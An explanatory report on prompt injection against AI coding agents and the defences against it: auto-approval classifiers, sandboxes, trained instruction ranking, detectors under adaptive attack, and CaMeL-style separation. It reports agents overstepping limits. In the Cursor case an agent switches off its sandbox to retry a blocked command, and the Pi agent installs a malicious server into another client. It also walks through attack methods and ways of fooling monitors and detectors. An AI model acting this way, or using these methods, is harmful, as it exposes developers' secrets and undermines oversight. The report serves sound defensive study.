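Anthropic closed the report as outside its threat model, because the user had trusted the folder and then approved the edit. In July it added that version 2.1.32 had introduced a warning about links on 5 February, nine days before Wiz reported the flaw. Wiz's table lists a later version, 2.1.42, for Claude Code, so the two accounts disagree on when the warning became effective.

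Anthropic's argument is weaker here than for changes to a trusted folder. Showing the file's real path adds no prompts, unlike asking again after each change, and the client can get that path from the operating system. A developer can hardly take responsibility for an edit to a file that the prompt did not show. Wiz recommends that clients look up the real path before asking for approval, warn the user if it is outside the project, and write nothing until the user approves.

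The Hacker News knew of no real attacks that used the flaw. It noted that Adversa AI had published the same pattern in May, against six agents including GitHub Copilot. After working in an unfamiliar repository, developers should check their SSH keys and command-line startup files, because Git does not report changes outside the project.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's approval prompts with a language-model classifier that allows or blocks each action. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, but enterprise customers still had to turn it on.

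Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains which actions the classifier reviews. Built-in tools that only read or search files run without review, as do actions covered by a narrow allow rule. Edits inside the project also skip review, since the developer can inspect them later through version control. The classifier reviews shell commands, web requests, calls to tool servers and file changes outside the project. Auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because they would let the riskiest commands run without review.

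The classifier first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reviews the same information again, reasoning step by step. It compares the action with more than twenty rules on such things as destroying data, sending it outside the firm, weakening security settings and running code from outside repositories. It then checks for exceptions and for evidence that the user authorised the action. By default, it trusts only the current repository, but a team can add its own servers and storage to what it trusts. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the client prompts the user.

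The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the results because hostile text usually arrives in them. In the web shop example, the classifier would receive "Fix the latest reported error" and a command to download and run an unfamiliar package, but not the forged crash report. That is enough reason to block the command. The disadvantage is that the classifier cannot determine whether a detail in a command came from a reliable source or the agent made it up.

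### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex in April 2026. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the main agent stays in the same sandbox with the same limits, but a separate agent, instead of the developer, reviews its requests to exceed them. At release, the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative to four of the denied actions and asked the user about the other three. With manual approval, all 720 actions would have interrupted a user.

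The reviewer approved 99.1% of requests in a sample that users had already approved. This suggests that it rarely blocks requests users would approve, but doesn't measure how well it stops attacks. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that they found ways to mislead the reviewer in tests, and that it doesn't check what an agent does inside the sandbox.

### The published error rates

The table gives the share of harmful actions that each vendor's system allowed in the vendor's own tests. OpenAI reported detection rates, which are converted here into miss rates. The vendors used different test cases, so the figures cannot be used to rank the two products.

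| Client | Harmful actions tested | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 17% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Claude Code | Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| Codex | Artificial cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 9.7% |
| Codex | Injections to run code, steal secrets or upload data | 0.7% |
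| Codex | The same injections plus deletion and tampering | 9.8% |

The 17% is the most informative figure because it comes from real sessions, but it represents only nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the branch's history. The same system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees.

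Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of them with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also caught about half of the previously missed attacks that Anthropic had not seen, which suggests that it had not just learned to recognise particular attacks.

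In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, most of which the testers had approved. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved and allowed only six that a tester had stopped. However, these commands were clearly dangerous, so they were an easier test than actions that look like a reasonable step in the task. Anthropic says that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

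Anthropic also used a model to grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks may explain part of the gap.

Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection by running 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with auto-review. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the Claude models even with permission checks bypassed, so auto mode had almost no room to improve the result. In Codex's Full Access mode, which also removes the sandbox, 19.03% of attempts succeeded. OpenAI has since updated auto-review.

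The attacks in that test targeted an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody had adapted them to auto mode. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, relays Johann Rehberger's claim that his later, far more successful attack could get Claude Code to run hostile code from a downloaded archive 80% of the time. In a few cases, auto mode blocked the agent's own attempt to stop the code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports that the AI Now Institute demonstrated another attack in July 2026. Text in a repository under review led both Claude Code and Codex to run hostile code that their automatic approval had judged safe.

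Automatic approval is least useful when the hostile instruction comes from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher got a colleague to paste into Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work but included a step that sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concludes that a classifier that looks for departures from the user's wishes has nothing to detect in such a case, and that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the theft.

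### File limits and network limits

In a sandbox, the operating system applies the same limits to a command and to every program the command starts, regardless of why the model issued the command. A sandbox is more dependable than a classifier because it does not have to recognise an attack, provided that its limits block what the attacker needs to do.

A sandbox needs both file and network limits, because each is weak without the other. If the developer ran the package recommended in the forged crash report with only file limits in place, the package could read the shop's source code, which the agent needs for its work, and send it to the attacker. With only network limits, the package could add a command to her startup files. That command would run outside the sandbox, with full network access, the next time she opened a terminal.

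According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can by default write only to the project folder but can read almost the entire disk, including SSH keys and cloud credentials. The sandbox therefore relies heavily on its network limits to protect them. Developers can and should block access to the folders that hold these secrets, because a command could still send a stolen key to any address the developer has approved.

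This happened in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. The product needed to contact Anthropic's own service, so that address was on the network filter's approved list. An outside researcher placed a file in the user's folder with hidden instructions and a key to another Anthropic account, and the agent uploaded the user's files to that account. The filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination. Anthropic now rejects requests that carry any other session's key. It also now treats each approved address as permission to use every function available there.

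The web shop has the same problem with its code-hosting service, where the attacker can also have an account. Claude Code's built-in filter checks the name of the destination but not the encrypted contents, so it cannot identify the account receiving an upload. An organisation can install its own filter that inspects the traffic, but this takes more work to set up.

### Defaults, operating systems and tool servers

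Claude Code's sandbox is optional. It uses Seatbelt, which is built into macOS, or bubblewrap, a separate program, on Linux. On Windows it runs only inside WSL2, the Linux environment that Windows provides. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. Codex is stricter. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that Codex uses a sandbox by default on the developer's machine, usually limited to the current project, with network access turned off.

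Developers need some network access to install packages or upload code. Claude Code prompts the developer for approval the first time a sandboxed command needs a new address, and the developer can approve common addresses in advance. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes network rules for the company's own staff that allow expected destinations, block unwanted ones and require approval for unfamiliar ones.

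Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. This figure measures convenience, not attacks stopped, but fewer prompts may help developers pay attention to those that remain. Some of these are among the riskiest, because the agent may ask to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox. An organisation can disable such retries and prevent Claude Code from starting without a sandbox.

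Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, hooks, local tool servers and several helper programs run outside it with the developer's full access. Claude Code's own tools for reading and editing files follow its permission rules instead, so a developer who blocks sandboxed commands from reading her SSH keys must also block the file-reading tool from reading them.

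To put all of this behind one boundary, Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* recommends running the whole client in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox program. Tool servers can be awkward to run this way. Anthropic first ran Cowork's local servers inside a virtual machine, but moved them out because they were hard to audit, broke when the virtual machine was updated, and sometimes needed databases or other programs on the user's computer.

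### Programs that trust what the agent writes

A sandboxed agent can also cause harm through the files it is allowed to change. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) describes flaws that Pillar Security found in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. In most cases, the agent wrote a file inside the project, as the sandbox permitted, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran the file or acted on its contents. An editor has many such programs, including extensions that inspect a project automatically. Other flaws involved commands that the client wrongly treated as safe, or services on the machine with more access than the agent.

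Pillar Security lists the flaws in Cursor and Codex as fixed. Google lowered the severity of the two in Antigravity because it considered them difficult to exploit, and Pillar Security records no fix for them. Cohen and colleagues recommend applying the agent's limits to helper programs too, and requiring approval when an agent creates or changes a file that can start such a program. They also want clients to record which files the agent wrote, and their company sells a product that does this. A team can reduce the risk without that product by running the editor and its extensions in the same container as the agent.

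A command sandbox may also not cover the browser built into a coding tool. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* reports that the security company Forever Security found flaws in those four products and in Claude Desktop. Vendors had relaxed normal browser rules so that agents could preview local projects. As a result, a local file opened in Codex, VS Code or Claude Desktop could read the rest of the disk, and a page opened in Copilot could display a false address.

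In Cursor, a web page could lead the agent to propose a hostile command, which the developer approved with one keypress. When the sandbox blocked the command, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. Forever Security says this did not work every time.

Cursor fixed its flaw on 1 October 2026 and GitHub fixed Copilot's on 13 October. Codex and VS Code had no fix as of 29 October. Microsoft and Anthropic declined Forever Security's reports because the developer had trusted the folder. However, Anthropic accepted a report that Noma Security filed one day after Forever's. OpenAI had not replied to Forever.

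### A comparison of added controls

*Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (Gore, 2026) tested whether outside security products improve the security of Claude Code and Codex. Gore ran 23 simple tests on each client, first without added controls and then with a filter for hostile content, a skill scanner, a ban on file-deletion commands and the sandbox program nono. A pass scored one point, and a partly successful attack scored half a point.

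| Control tested | Claude Code before | Claude Code after | Codex before | Codex after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter | 66.7% | 66.7% | 61.1% | 61.1% |
| Skill scanner | 58.3% | 100% | 16.7% | 75.0% |
| Ban on deletion commands | 50.0% | 100% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Sandbox | 58.3% | 100% | 50.0% | 83.3% |
| All tests | 60.9% | 87.0% | 45.7% | 69.6% |

The content filter reacted in only one of its nine tests and also wrongly flagged the skill scanner as an attack. The sandbox helped both clients, but nono's network filter conflicted with Codex's own, so Codex ran without it. Anyone who adds a second sandbox to a client should check that both work.

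Gore set both clients to allow every action, so the scores do not show which is safer by default. The percentages also imply six tests of the sandbox and only two of the deletion ban, so a single result could change a score considerably. Gore wanted to find out whether each control worked at all, and did not test them against an attacker trying to get around them.

Gore also built his own client from the open-source agent Pi, with the scanner, the deletion ban and nono already included. It passed every test of those three controls, as Claude Code did. He then asked the unprotected version of Pi to install a malicious tool server. Pi does not support tool servers, so the agent searched the disk, found Claude Code and installed the server there instead. A sandbox that limits where the agent can write would have prevented this, so sandboxes are useful even when no attacker has planned for the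 situation.

### Which attacks each control stops in the web shop

Suppose the developer uses Claude Code with its command sandbox turned on and has already trusted the shop's folder. She can approve actions herself or use auto mode. The table shows how each control would handle five attacks, based on its documented behaviour.

| Attack | Approval prompt | Auto mode | Command sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
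| A forged crash report recommends an unknown package | Works if she recognises the danger | Likely to block it | Limits where the package can write and what it can contact |
| A test file contains code that steals secrets | No prompt, because the allow rule covers tests | Unlikely to help, because running tests is normal | Asks before the code contacts a new address |
| A poisoned tool description sends private code to a public repository | Works if she reads the arguments | Likely to block it, because it checks whether the destination is public | No protection, because the tool server runs outside |
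| A changed settings file starts a hostile tool server | No prompt for each action of the server | No review of the server's own code | No protection, because the server runs outside |
| A forged crash report leads the agent to remove a security check | Works if she reads the edit | No review of edits inside the project | No protection, because the agent may edit the project |

The hostile test file is the best argument for a sandbox. The developer asked for tests and the command is her usual one, so neither she nor a classifier has much reason to object. But the code has to send the secret somewhere, and the sandbox can block any address she hasn't approved. The secret can still get out if the code uses an address she has already approved, or if she approves a new one without thinking.

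Running the whole client in a container would also stop the hostile tool server from reading keys stored outside the container on her laptop. However, the client would still give the hostile server the access token meant for the code-hosting server.

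## Training, detection and separating data from instructions

A sandbox limits the damage after an injection succeeds. Developers of models and clients also try to prevent injections from succeeding by training the model to disregard hostile text, running detectors for it, or designing the agent so that untrusted text cannot determine its actions.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

The instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of text in a model's context. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* describes a version by Wallace and colleagues that puts the system prompt first, the user's instructions second, and tool results and other outside content last. The model is trained on conversations in which these sources conflict, and it learns to follow the higher-ranked one. For example, if a developer asks for a bug fix and a web page contains an instruction to upload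 the repository, the model should fix the bug without uploading the repository.

The model learns this ranking only as a tendency, and no separate program enforces it. The ranking also depends on how the client labels text. Claude Code sends CLAUDE.md to the model as a user message, so a hostile line in that file has the same rank as the developer's own words. The ranking doesn't help much against a forged crash report, because the report doesn't appear to conflict with the developer's request.

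OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes adversarial training with GPT-Red, an automated agent that attacks the model so that it learns to resist hostile instructions while still completing the user's task. In OpenAI's own tests, the share of indirect injections that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. On tests of the instruction hierarchy, the model resisted attacks 99.99% of the time. Tests by outsiders are better evidence, because GPT-Red also supplied the attacks for these tests and Astra had already trained against a similar attacker.

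### Injection results in the 2026 system cards

A system card is the report on capabilities and safety tests that a developer publishes with a model. Anthropic and OpenAI now both use a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan for the prompt injection tests in their system cards. It includes attacks on agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer.

The table shows how often at least one attack succeeded within the stated number of attempts. The Opus 4.5 and 4.6 coding figures come from CoderLegion's *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter*, and those for operating a graphical interface come from VentureBeat. Both repeat figures from Anthropic's February 2026 card for Opus 4.6. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and Astra's come from OpenAI's card.

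| Model and test | Safeguards outside the model | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, coding | Off | 0.7% | 17.5% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | Off | 0% | 0% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Off | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | On | – | 57.1% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | Not specified | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
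| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | Not specified | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan | On | – | 8.5% within 15 |

Both companies' models have improved quickly, but the last two rows aren't exactly comparable. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is listed at 20.0% within 15 attempts in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's, so the companies must have used different attacks or settings. Meta's Muse Spark was the most resistant model from another company in Anthropic's comparison, at 16.5%.

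Google has published less. According to VentureBeat, its card for Gemini 3 gives no absolute attack rates. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports outside figures from an earlier Gray Swan test, in which attack rates against Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 reached 92%.

The risk depends on the kind of access as well as the model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding test, but when it operated a graphical interface, a single attack succeeded almost one time in five. A team that lets its coding agent control a browser or desktop should therefore not rely on the coding score. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an improvement since then, with no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software.

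Boris Cherny of Anthropic makes a stronger claim for combined defences. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes him as saying that the success rate falls to "~0" when Opus 5 runs with injection probes and Claude Code's auto mode. Johann Rehberger's reported success against Opus 5 in auto mode casts doubt on this claim. Gray Swan's attacks on Astra came from contests in the first months of 2026, well before the model's release, so their creators probably did not design them to beat it. A low score on such a set shows that a model resists known attacks, but an attacker who studies the new model may succeed much more often.

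### Why a low rate still matters

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% attack success rate in one of Anthropic's tests as a meaningful risk. The reason is that attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

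1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 1% and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Someone forging crash reports can easily send a hundred.

The published results show that attempts in these tests are not independent. If they were, the success rate against Opus 4.5 in the coding test would be about 75% after 200 attempts, but the measured rate was 17.5%. In the Gray Swan test that The Decoder reports, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. With independent attempts, that rate would rise to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. For Opus 5, the rate within 15 attempts would be 3.0% if they were independent, but it was measured at 2.0%.

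The formula gives too high a result because p is an average over scenarios that differ in difficulty. Suppose an attack works 2% of the time in half the scenarios and never in the rest. The average for one attempt is 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in only about 43% of scenarios, because more attempts don't help in the other half. A developer therefore can't calculate her risk from a single-attempt rate. She needs success rates measured over many attempts, preferably by type of task.

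The formula can also give too low a result, because it assumes that attempts are independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal, as Tenet's researchers did, has a better chance on the next attempt.

When an attacker targets many developers at once, the average number of victims does not depend on whether their agents fail independently. If the agents all run the same model and tend to fail together, the actual number varies more around the same average.

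### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used such attacks against twelve published defences. For most of these defences, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero, usually against a fixed list of known attacks.

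All the adaptive attacks follow the same cycle. The attacker proposes some text, scores the result, keeps the best attempts and uses them to write better ones. The researchers did this in four ways:

- In gradient-based attacks, they used the model's internal calculations to find which changes of wording would make the desired output more likely.
- In reinforcement learning, an attacking model tried a text, saw the response and its score, and revised the text over five rounds. The researchers then adjusted the attacking model to favour what had worked.
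- In search-based attacks, one language model rewrote the most promising earlier attempts, and another rated the results from 1 to 10.
- In a public contest with $20,000 in prizes, more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand.

Two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules. Attacks succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. The other ten defences are meant to stop prompt injection.

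| Defence | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of injections | All cases tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate model | Above 90% |
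| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate model | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | Above 80% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no injections. Human attackers beat every challenge in the contest. In a smaller comparison on the same scenarios, the human attackers as a group succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

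Detectors struggle because successful attack texts can resemble ordinary workplace notes. One that got past Protect AI's detector described a supposed company policy requiring staff to log each rescheduled meeting by deleting a certain file. A detector strict enough to catch it would also flag many genuine notes. Nasr and colleagues found that combining several detectors did not solve the problem, though they still consider detectors useful against careless attackers.

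These rates are for a very capable attacker. The search could try many texts on each test case, so a 95% success rate can't be compared with a system card's figure for one attempt. It also received the detectors' confidence scores. A stranger who sends a crash report to the web shop would not see those scores, but could get similar feedback by testing texts on their own copy of a publicly available detector. The agent tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks such as handling messages and travel bookings, so they do not measure how often the same defences would fail in a coding agent.

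The findings on training may not apply to every model trained against attacks. Nasr and colleagues explain that training on a fixed set of attacks has also failed in image recognition, where the only training that gave meaningful protection kept generating new attacks against the model as it changed. OpenAI's use of an automated attacker appears closer to that method, and this may help explain Astra's better results.

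*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, a survey of 78 studies, is an unreliable guide to these numbers. It gives PIGuard's failure rate as 89% instead of 71%, and credits Nasr and colleagues with results for two detectors they did not test. Its abstract gives totals of 42 attack techniques and 18 defences, but its list of contributions gives 31 and 12. The survey reports success rates from other papers without repeating the experiments, so readers should check any figure against the original study.

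### Security rules in the system prompt

A firm that uses a model through an outside provider usually cannot retrain it, but it can add security rules to the system prompt. *SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) generates such rules automatically from records of known attacks and earlier failures. The rules are written as a skill, but the client loads the whole text at the start of each session. If loading were left to the model, a hostile first request could prevent it.

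The researchers tested the rules with six language models on RedCode, a benchmark of harmful requests to coding agents. Without a defence, the agents carried out 67.4% of the harmful actions. A general set of rules covering every type of attack reduced this to 43.6%, about the same as Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens requests. Rules for a group of related attacks reduced it to 36.2%, and rules for one known type of attack reduced it to 14.5%. All the sets had the same maximum length, so the general one had less room for detail about each attack. The general rules worked better against requests to write malware, lowering the average severity score from 3.37 to 0.58.

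The 14.5% is a best case because it depends on knowing which attack to expect, and a developer rarely knows that in advance. Skill-Inject's prohibitions also relied on that knowledge. The general rules still let through more than two-fifths of the harmful actions, so they cannot replace limits on what the agent can access.

The test also provides little evidence about prompt injection, because RedCode's harmful instructions came as requests to the agent. Wu and colleagues make no claim about instructions hidden in a project's files, and they did not test attacks adapted to the rules. The protection against harmful actions weakened when they presented harmful requests as part of a role for the model to play.

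The rules seem to cause honest users little trouble. The agents refused 0.14% of 731 descriptions of ordinary programming tasks on safety grounds. The researchers did not measure whether the rules made agents worse at completing the tasks.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, a design Google DeepMind published in 2025, does not depend on the model recognising hostile text. It builds on the Dual LLM pattern, proposed by Willison in April 2023, in which a privileged model can use tools but never reads untrusted content, and a quarantined model reads that content but has no tools. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL labels data and checks the labels before each tool call.

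Suppose the web shop's developer asks the agent to file an issue in the shop's repository about the latest crash. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

1. The privileged model receives her request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The plan is to fetch the latest report, extract the error type, file name and line number, and create an issue containing them. The privileged model does not see the report.
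2. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, runs the plan. It fetches the report and labels it with its source and with who may read it.
3. The interpreter gives the report to the quarantined model, which returns the three details in a fixed format. The interpreter labels these as untrusted too.
4. Before creating the issue, the interpreter runs the firm's security policy. The policy checks the tool, its arguments and their labels. For example, it can require that the repository's name came from the developer, and that everyone who can read the repository may also read the crash details.

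If a forged report contains an instruction to publish the payroll code, the quarantined model may attempt to follow it but has no tool to publish anything. The privileged model never reads the instruction, so the plan stays the same. At worst, the attacker can put false details in the issue.

False details can be dangerous in other tasks, so the Dual LLM pattern needed the labels. In an example by Nikolaou and colleagues, the plan is to look up Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him a message. An attacker who writes in the channel cannot add a step to the plan, but can get the quarantined model to return a different address. CaMeL's interpreter records that the address came from an untrusted source, so a policy can block the message.

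The labels have to follow the data through every step. In CaMeLoT, a value calculated from several inputs takes the label of the least trusted one. In Tenet's attack through Seer, this rule would have labelled Seer's answer untrusted because it drew on a stranger's report.

### What the separation costs

According to the survey, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security. The guarantee covers only what the policies prohibit, so a firm that writes a careless policy can still lose data. The remaining 23% overstates how much the design reduces task completion, because an agent without any defence would also fail some tasks.

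Some tasks are impossible under CaMeL in principle. Behuve Research's *Capability-Based Data Flow Enforcement Against Prompt Injection* gives the example of a user who asks the agent to do whatever a certain email requests. The privileged model can't plan the actions without reading the email, which CaMeL forbids. The quarantined model may also lack the context to extract the right details, but letting it send questions to the privileged model would give an attacker a way to reach that model.

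CaMeL checks each call only when the plan reaches it, so an agent may work for a long time before a policy stops the last step. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before the first tool call. It converts the plan into a diagram of every path the plan could take, and a program called a model checker tests each path against the firm's rules. A rule might forbid the agent from sending messages to untrusted recipients, or require it to confirm a security alert before it disconnects a computer. If a path breaks a rule, the checker sends a description of that path to the privileged model, which revises the plan.

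*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warned that Python makes this kind of advance checking difficult. CaMeLoT avoids this problem by accepting only simple programs and assuming that a loop could end after any number of repetitions. That assumption keeps it from missing violations inside loops, but can also make it reject safe plans. Checks that depend on actual values, such as the address found in a chat channel, must still wait until the plan runs.

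### Why coding is a hard case

The developer's request in the issue-filing task contains enough information for a plan, but a request like "Fix the latest reported error" does not, because each step depends on what the agent has just read. The agent has to read the crash report to learn which file is involved, then read that file to find the fault, and perhaps follow the fault into other files. If the repository counts as untrusted, the privileged model cannot read any of this, so it cannot write a useful plan.

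The quarantined model could read the code and write the fix, and the interpreter could pass the fix into a pull request, but the fix would be labelled untrusted. A policy that blocks untrusted text from the repository would block every fix, while one that allows it would also let through a fix that removes a security check. Harmful and legitimate fixes would have the same label because they come from the same sources. Running the tests raises a similar problem because it executes code that the quarantined model has just written.

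The firm could instead trust its own repository and treat only the crash report as hostile. The privileged model could then read the code freely, and the design would still protect it from the stranger's report. This is reasonable for a repository that only colleagues can change, if they review each other's work. It does not help a developer who has downloaded a stranger's project, or the maintainer of a public project who wants an agent to review outsiders' pull requests.

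Work on such designs in 2026 has not yet shown that they suit coding agents. Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeLoT on AgentDojo, on security operations tasks, and on turning requirements in users' prompts into rules that the model checker can test. PYMNTS mentions Microsoft's FIDES, which also controls information flow to prevent indirect injection, but gives no results for programming tasks. Claude Code's auto mode applies a small part of the idea by withholding tool results from the classifier that approves commands, but the model that writes the commands still reads those results.

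A partial separation may be more practical. In the web shop, a quarantined model could read each crash report and return only the error type, file name and line number. The client would check that the error type is on a known list, the file exists and the line number is valid, then pass all three to an ordinary coding agent. The agent would never see a forged heading or a recommended package, so Tenet's attack would fail. An attacker could still send the agent to the wrong file, but without instructions for what to do there.

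If the client hid the customer's text from the agent, the developer would lose some of the evidence she needs. The checkout crashed on text a customer typed into the address field, and the agent may need that text to reproduce the fault. The client could store the text as a value in a test without showing it to the agent. But if the test fails and prints the address in its error message, the agent will see the text unless the client also removes it from the test output.

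## What vendors and public bodies advise

Vendors mostly advise users to choose servers carefully, limit what the agent can reach and review its work. Little of their published advice concerns separating data from instructions. Anthropic does this for most web pages in Claude Code by having a separate model call read the page and pass only its answer to the main model. That answer can still repeat a stranger's advice, as Sentry's Seer did.

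The security pages and lists of risks discussed here are advice, and none of the texts is a law. The Model Context Protocol's specification sets mandatory rules, such as that a server must check whether a token was issued for it, but software that breaks them can often still connect. Managed settings, which an organisation's administrators deploy to developers' machines, have more practical force because the client applies them even if the developer disagrees.

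### The vendors' advice compared

The table compares Claude Code, Codex, Copilot in VS Code, and Copilot cloud agent, which runs on GitHub's servers and submits its changes as a pull request. Its sources are Anthropic's security page as of November 2026, OpenAI's documentation as of June 2026, GitHub's description of the cloud agent's risks, and Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code*.

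| Question | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot cloud agent | Copilot in VS Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which servers to connect | Your own, or those of providers you trust | Those on the firm's approved list, if it has one | Those the enterprise has planned for | Those whose source and command you have reviewed |
| Who vouches for them | Anthropic reviews directory listings but audits no server's security | The firm's administrator | The enterprise | The user or administrator |
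| What needs a person's approval | Little in auto mode; edits and most commands in manual mode | Edits outside the project, network access, tools marked destructive | Merging and, by default, running automated workflows | In manual mode, actions not already approved |
| Default network access | No system-level limit unless the sandbox is on | Off for commands | GitHub and common package sources | Open, even in the sandbox |
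| Project files | Trust dialog, then usually a prompt for servers | Existing settings folders are read-only to the agent | Setup steps run outside the firewall | After trust, the project's servers can start without another prompt |
| What administrators can lock | Permissions, servers, hooks, sandbox limits | Sandbox and approval modes, servers, hooks, file reads | Firewall and permitted addresses | Permission levels, servers, plugins, sandbox minimums |
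| The user's part | Review commands and changes to critical files | Review changes like any other pull request | Review and merge the work | Check changes, tests and effects outside the project |

In replies to researchers, Google said that loading changed tool servers in a trusted folder is intended behaviour, and Cursor said that users are responsible for hidden text in rules files.

In a 2025 version of its Claude Code security page, Anthropic described write operations as "strictly confined to the project scope" and made users responsible for reviewing code and commands before approving them. The current page omits the sentence on responsibility and explains that the project boundary is only a permission prompt, so an approved command can write anywhere the developer's account can. The newer description is more useful because it shows why a developer also needs the sandbox.

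GitHub's cloud agent has the strictest rules on who can direct it and what happens to its work. Only people with write access can start it, and GitHub never passes it comments from anyone else. It can push to only one branch and cannot approve or merge its own pull request. The person who asked for the pull request cannot approve it either. Without that rule, an agent with its own account could count as the author, leaving the requester free to approve the work.

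GitHub removes hidden text, such as HTML comments, from issues before the agent reads them. But if a colleague assigns the agent an issue that a stranger wrote, the stranger's visible words may still reach the model.

### Microsoft's advice on tool descriptions

On 30 June, Microsoft (2026) published guidance on poisoned tool descriptions. Its example is an invoice-handling agent built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for making business agents. The finance team connects it to an outside tool server that checks suppliers' bank details. The service owner approves the server, but nobody reviews its security.

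An update to the server leaves the tool's name and summary unchanged but adds instructions to its description. The agent is now instructed to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to each call, supposedly to help detect fraud. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent follows these instructions. The server returns a normal answer and sends the invoice summary to the attacker. Default monitoring may raise no alert, because the agent uses only data the analyst is allowed to read and calls only an approved server.

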